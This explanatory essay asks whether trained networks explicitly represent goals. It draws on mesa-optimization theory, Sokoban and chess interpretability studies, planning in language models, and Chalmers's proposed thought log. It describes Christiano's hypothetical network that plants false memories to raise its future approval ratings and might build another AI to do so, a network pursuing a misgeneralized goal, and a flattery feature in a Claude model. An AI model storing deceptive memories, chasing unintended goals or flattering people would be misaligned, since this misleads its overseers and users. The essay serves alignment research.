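In the delivery robot's code, the variable `goal` holds the place the robot is driving to, and anyone who overwrites it can send the robot somewhere else. Classical planning programs take a goal as data in the same way and search for actions that would achieve it:

```
def make_plan(here, goal):
    routes = possible_routes(here)
    successful = [r for r in routes if r.end == goal]
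    return shortest(successful)
```

This function lists the routes from the robot's position, keeps those that end at the goal and returns the shortest. It works for any destination on the map. Replacing the charger's coordinates with a customer's address changes every later plan, and the rest of the program can stay as it is.

The function also favours short routes because its last line calls `shortest`, but no variable holds that preference. In Cummins's terms, the planner represents its destination but only executes its preference for short routes. A programmer can see both in the source code. Someone who searches a trained network's activations for its goals might find the ones it represents but miss the ones it only executes.

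### A goal that nobody wrote

A programmer who doesn't want a program to pursue a goal can normally just not give it one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains in Arbital's *Optimization and goals* why this might not work when gradient descent produces the program. In his example, a recurrent network controls a robot using two learned functions, A and S:

aₜ = A(sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = S(sₜ, xₜ)

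Here xₜ is what the robot's sensors detect at step t, sₜ is its memory and aₜ is its action. People rate how much they approve of each action, and training maximizes the total of these ratings. A only picks the action people would approve of most, given the current memory. The design seems to rule out long-term plans.

But S has to choose what to keep in a limited memory, and the best choice depends on what the robot will need later. Training therefore favours an S that predicts the future and picks memories that will lead to high ratings. This is harmless during training, because the recorded actions came from earlier versions of the network and a different memory could not have changed them. Once the network controls the robot, its memories affect what the robot does and therefore what happens next. S might then store a false memory that the user asked the robot to write down some fact.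 The robot would get poor ratings for a few steps while writing it down, but would get better ratings later because the note would remind it of the fact. In an extreme case that Christiano admits is facetious, the false memory is a request to build another AI that maximizes the robot's future ratings.

The story depends on S being capable enough to exploit a pattern that never appeared in training. Christiano expects a weak S to have no goals and thinks a powerful one might have them, but he doesn't know whether they would appear before or after human-level performance. He considers having people approve the memory updates too, but then engineers would have to work out how the system should store its knowledge.

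Nobody wrote "maximize future ratings" into this network. The example leaves open whether any state in the network would represent that goal, or whether S would only choose memories as if it had the goal.

### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of a network with a goal of its own. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective "that is explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because only its designer searched for a way to do that.

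Gradient descent is an optimizer, and it might produce a network that is also an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective, which can differ from the training objective. Suppose a network is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It might learn to seek red things instead of doors. In a building with blue doors, it would skilfully find its way to red objects that aren't doors.

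They also describe why training might favour search. Suppose training can do a total amount P of optimization, and the network will face N situations that each need a different strategy. Producing a network that can do an amount x of its own searching uses up f(x), and training has to divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) = 10x and there is only one situation, each unit of search uses up ten units of optimization power and adds one, so the best network does no searching. With 20 situations, the ten units are spread across all of them, so each situation loses half a unit and gains one, and more search is better. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it shows why varied environments could favour mesa-optimizers.

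The definition doesn't specify what "explicitly represented" means. A strict reading would exclude gradient descent. The training program for the battery network contains its objective as the instruction `(network(readings, weights) - hours) ** 2`, and by Cummins's standard the program executes this instruction but doesn't represent it. A very loose reading would include the bottle cap, because an observer can infer an objective from its behaviour. A reasonable middle position requires an identifiable part of the system to score the options and the search to use those scores to choose. To show that a network meets this condition, researchers would have to find the options and scores inside it, then test whether changing the scores changes the choice.

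### Behaving as if there were a goal

A robot in a corridor of 100 squares uses a table of moves to reach a charger at the left end. The entry for every square on the way is "move left". From the outside, the robot behaves exactly like a planner whose goal is the charger, but no entry in the table stands for the charger. If someone moves the charger to the other end, the planner needs only one new number, while almost every entry in the table has to change.

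A system can behave as if it had a goal even if none of its states represents that goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this is normal, because very different weights can produce behaviour that serves the same goal. It describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A separate classifier, given a network's raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned.

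This is weak evidence about goals because the tasks consisted of sorting points into two groups, which requires no planning, and the experiment did not examine activations. Given the meaning of the inputs, GPT-6 Astra could identify from a network's weights which game the network had learned, so a network's task can sometimes be inferred from its weights. Determining whether a particular network represents a goal requires studying that network.

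### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square.

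Linear probes used these numbers to predict whether a box would later leave a square, whether the player would later move onto it, and the direction of each move. They did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, as if it were using the time to plan.

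The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activations so that the probes would classify the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as planned. In the third layer, this made the player solve the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random directions. Similar changes to a box's route worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random directions. The effect on boxes was much weaker in the first layer, where the two rates were 56.2% and 31.5%.

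Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read plans in a network of the same design without probes. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of planned paths. In one such channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for box movements produced the intended move 86.3% of the time. Editing those for the player's own movements worked only 53.2% of the time, partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

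The researchers could also follow much of the planning in the weights. Some weights extend a path forwards from a box, and others extend one backwards from a target. When a path hits a wall, a negative value spreads back along the path and erases it, so another path can form. If two paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This is a search, but the network represents only part of its objective. Some channels mark where the targets are, so those locations are explicit under almost any definition. Taufeeque and colleagues report no channel that represents the rule that boxes belong on targets, although they could not interpret 21 of the channels. A target works as a goal because the weights start paths at it.

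The network's preference for short routes is even less explicit. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, but the path channels do not record how long a path is. The network usually chooses the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target first. Like the call to `shortest` in the planner, the preference exists only in how the network searches. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

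Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and shows that such agents exist. Their conclusion is reasonable if an objective counts as explicit when identifiable states score the options, because the strength of a path is much like a score. A stricter definition would count the targets' locations and the planned moves as explicit, but not the whole objective.

### A chess solution that the network discards

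Earlier evidence of planning came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose neural network normally guides a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the network without the search, on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker version could not. A probe predicted, with 92% accuracy, the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activations at that later move's destination square with those from a slightly different board had an unusually large effect on the current move, lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13% on average.

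The network therefore represents future moves and uses them, but it doesn't always act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer, but the final output was a different and usually safer move. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move.

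The researchers tested whether a preference for safe play was responsible by steering the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles from a general set but failed 129 it had previously solved.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that had provided the training targets, and it gave the correct move an average weight of 93.1%, which suggests that training had not simply rewarded the safer moves. The network's preference for safer moves probably came from ordinary positions, where caution usually works. Nobody has worked out how the network implements this preference. Someone who had read the winning plan in an earlier layer would have wrongly predicted that the network would follow it.

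### Targets and plans in language models

A language model that acts as an agent often receives its goal as text, which is an explicit representation that anyone can read and replace. It is harder to tell how the model represents that goal internally and whether it also pursues other goals.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes written as text. A probe with a hidden layer could recover a rough map of the maze from the activations, including the approximate location of the goal. After the model had reasoned in writing, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to decode. Patching the activations changed what the model did only when it covered all layers at once, and only at the text of the maze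 or just before the answer. The researchers could therefore read the goal's approximate location, but they had not isolated a state that the model used to steer towards it.

The model also behaved as if it had a goal that was not in its instructions. Some mazes included a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. They do not identify a state that represents a goal of collecting keys, and a learned habit could explain the behaviour equally well.

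Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that most earlier studies of planning in language models looked for a goal but not for reasoning towards it. They require that a state representing a future word cause the model both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant".

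The largest of the five Qwen3 models, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the smallest always chose "a". Removing the features for words such as "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen the wrong article. The models planned much less when completing rhyming couplets. They often chose a rhyme early but rarely adapted the rest of the line to it.

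Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can find information about a later word that the model doesn't use to choose that word. In large models from three families, linear probes could predict the second line's rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time, though the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across only five pairs of prompts. In the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, it had almost no effect. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line. A rhyme about eight tokens ahead is also a much smaller aim than the long-term goals that concern safety researchers.

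### Why it might matter whether a goal is explicit

An explicit goal gives engineers something to find and change, as the Sokoban experiments show. It may also make a system more capable in new situations. A planner can pursue the same goal on a map it has never seen, but a table of moves fails wherever its entries don't match the map. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level. This flexibility would be dangerous if the goal were harmful. The network that seeks red objects is worrying because it would still be good at finding them in a new building.

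Hubinger and colleagues express doubt about the distinction in a footnote. They worry mainly about a system that consistently pushes the world in a harmful direction, and they are unsure whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that. A large network might learn enough habits to cover most situations it encounters. In the chess network, a general tendency towards safe play overrode a solution that look-ahead had already found.

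An implicit goal could also be harder to remove, just as moving the charger was harder for the robot with the table. Whether a goal is explicit therefore seems a better guide to how engineers could correct a network than to how dangerous the network is. Failing to find a harmful goal in the activations is only weak evidence that the network will not act as if it had one.

### Telling a goal from a belief

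When researchers do find a state that stands for something, they still have to work out whether it is a goal. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat, which can represent that a room is at 60 degrees and have the goal that it be at 70:

```
if temperature < target:
    heat()
```

Once the room reaches the thermostat's target of 70 degrees, `temperature` and `target` hold the same number, but the program uses them differently. In a room at 60 degrees, overwriting `temperature` with 75 turns the heating off, while overwriting `target` with 75 keeps it on for longer. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the syntax of a goal representation from its semantics, but this distinction doesn't identify the thermostat's goal, because both variables have the same form and stand for a temperature. A probe that found "70 degrees" would not show which variable was the goal.

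Chalmers suggests that having beliefs and goals is plausibly, in part, a matter of how they link to each other and to actions. Roughly, a system has a goal if it acts in ways that would achieve the goal if its beliefs were true. The thought-logging system he proposes would therefore have to infer a network's attitude to each proposition from the network's computation, and perhaps its surroundings. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and the goal of making that move. Ideally, the log would also give the program's reasons and the mechanisms behind each entry.

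No existing method comes close to producing such a log, though several could supply parts of it. The table summarizes Chalmers's assessment.

| Method | What it could log | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | A fact chosen in advance | Unexpected facts, and so far goals and probabilities |
| Probes | Belief-like states whose correct values researchers know | Anything nobody trained a probe for, and probably goals |
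| Sparse autoencoders | Many active concepts, without choosing them in advance | How concepts combine, and usually the attitude |
| Written reasoning | Whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Whatever the model leaves out or misreports |

Causal tracing uses activation patching to find where a network handles a particular fact. Researchers used it to find the layer that mattered most when a model answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then edited that layer so that the model answered Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when asked to name a tower in Rome, it did not mention the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had not given it a fully general belief.

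Probes can recover some propositions with internal structure. One system that Chalmers describes uses separate probes to identify names and countries and another to match them, so it can report that Greg lives in Italy. It still covers only the kinds of facts its designers chose. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended, but their features can be hard to classify. One feature in a Claude model was active when the model flattered people. The model might have had the goal of flattering them, or it might just have tended to do so without representing that tendency at all.

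Natural-language autoencoders, which appeared after Chalmers's assessment, come closer to the format he wants, though their explanations contain false claims.

A complete log may be impossible even in principle, because a single belief, such as one about the number of planets, implies endless others. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to active attitudes. For the Sokoban player, such a log could list the targets and the planned pushes but would leave out the preference for short routes.
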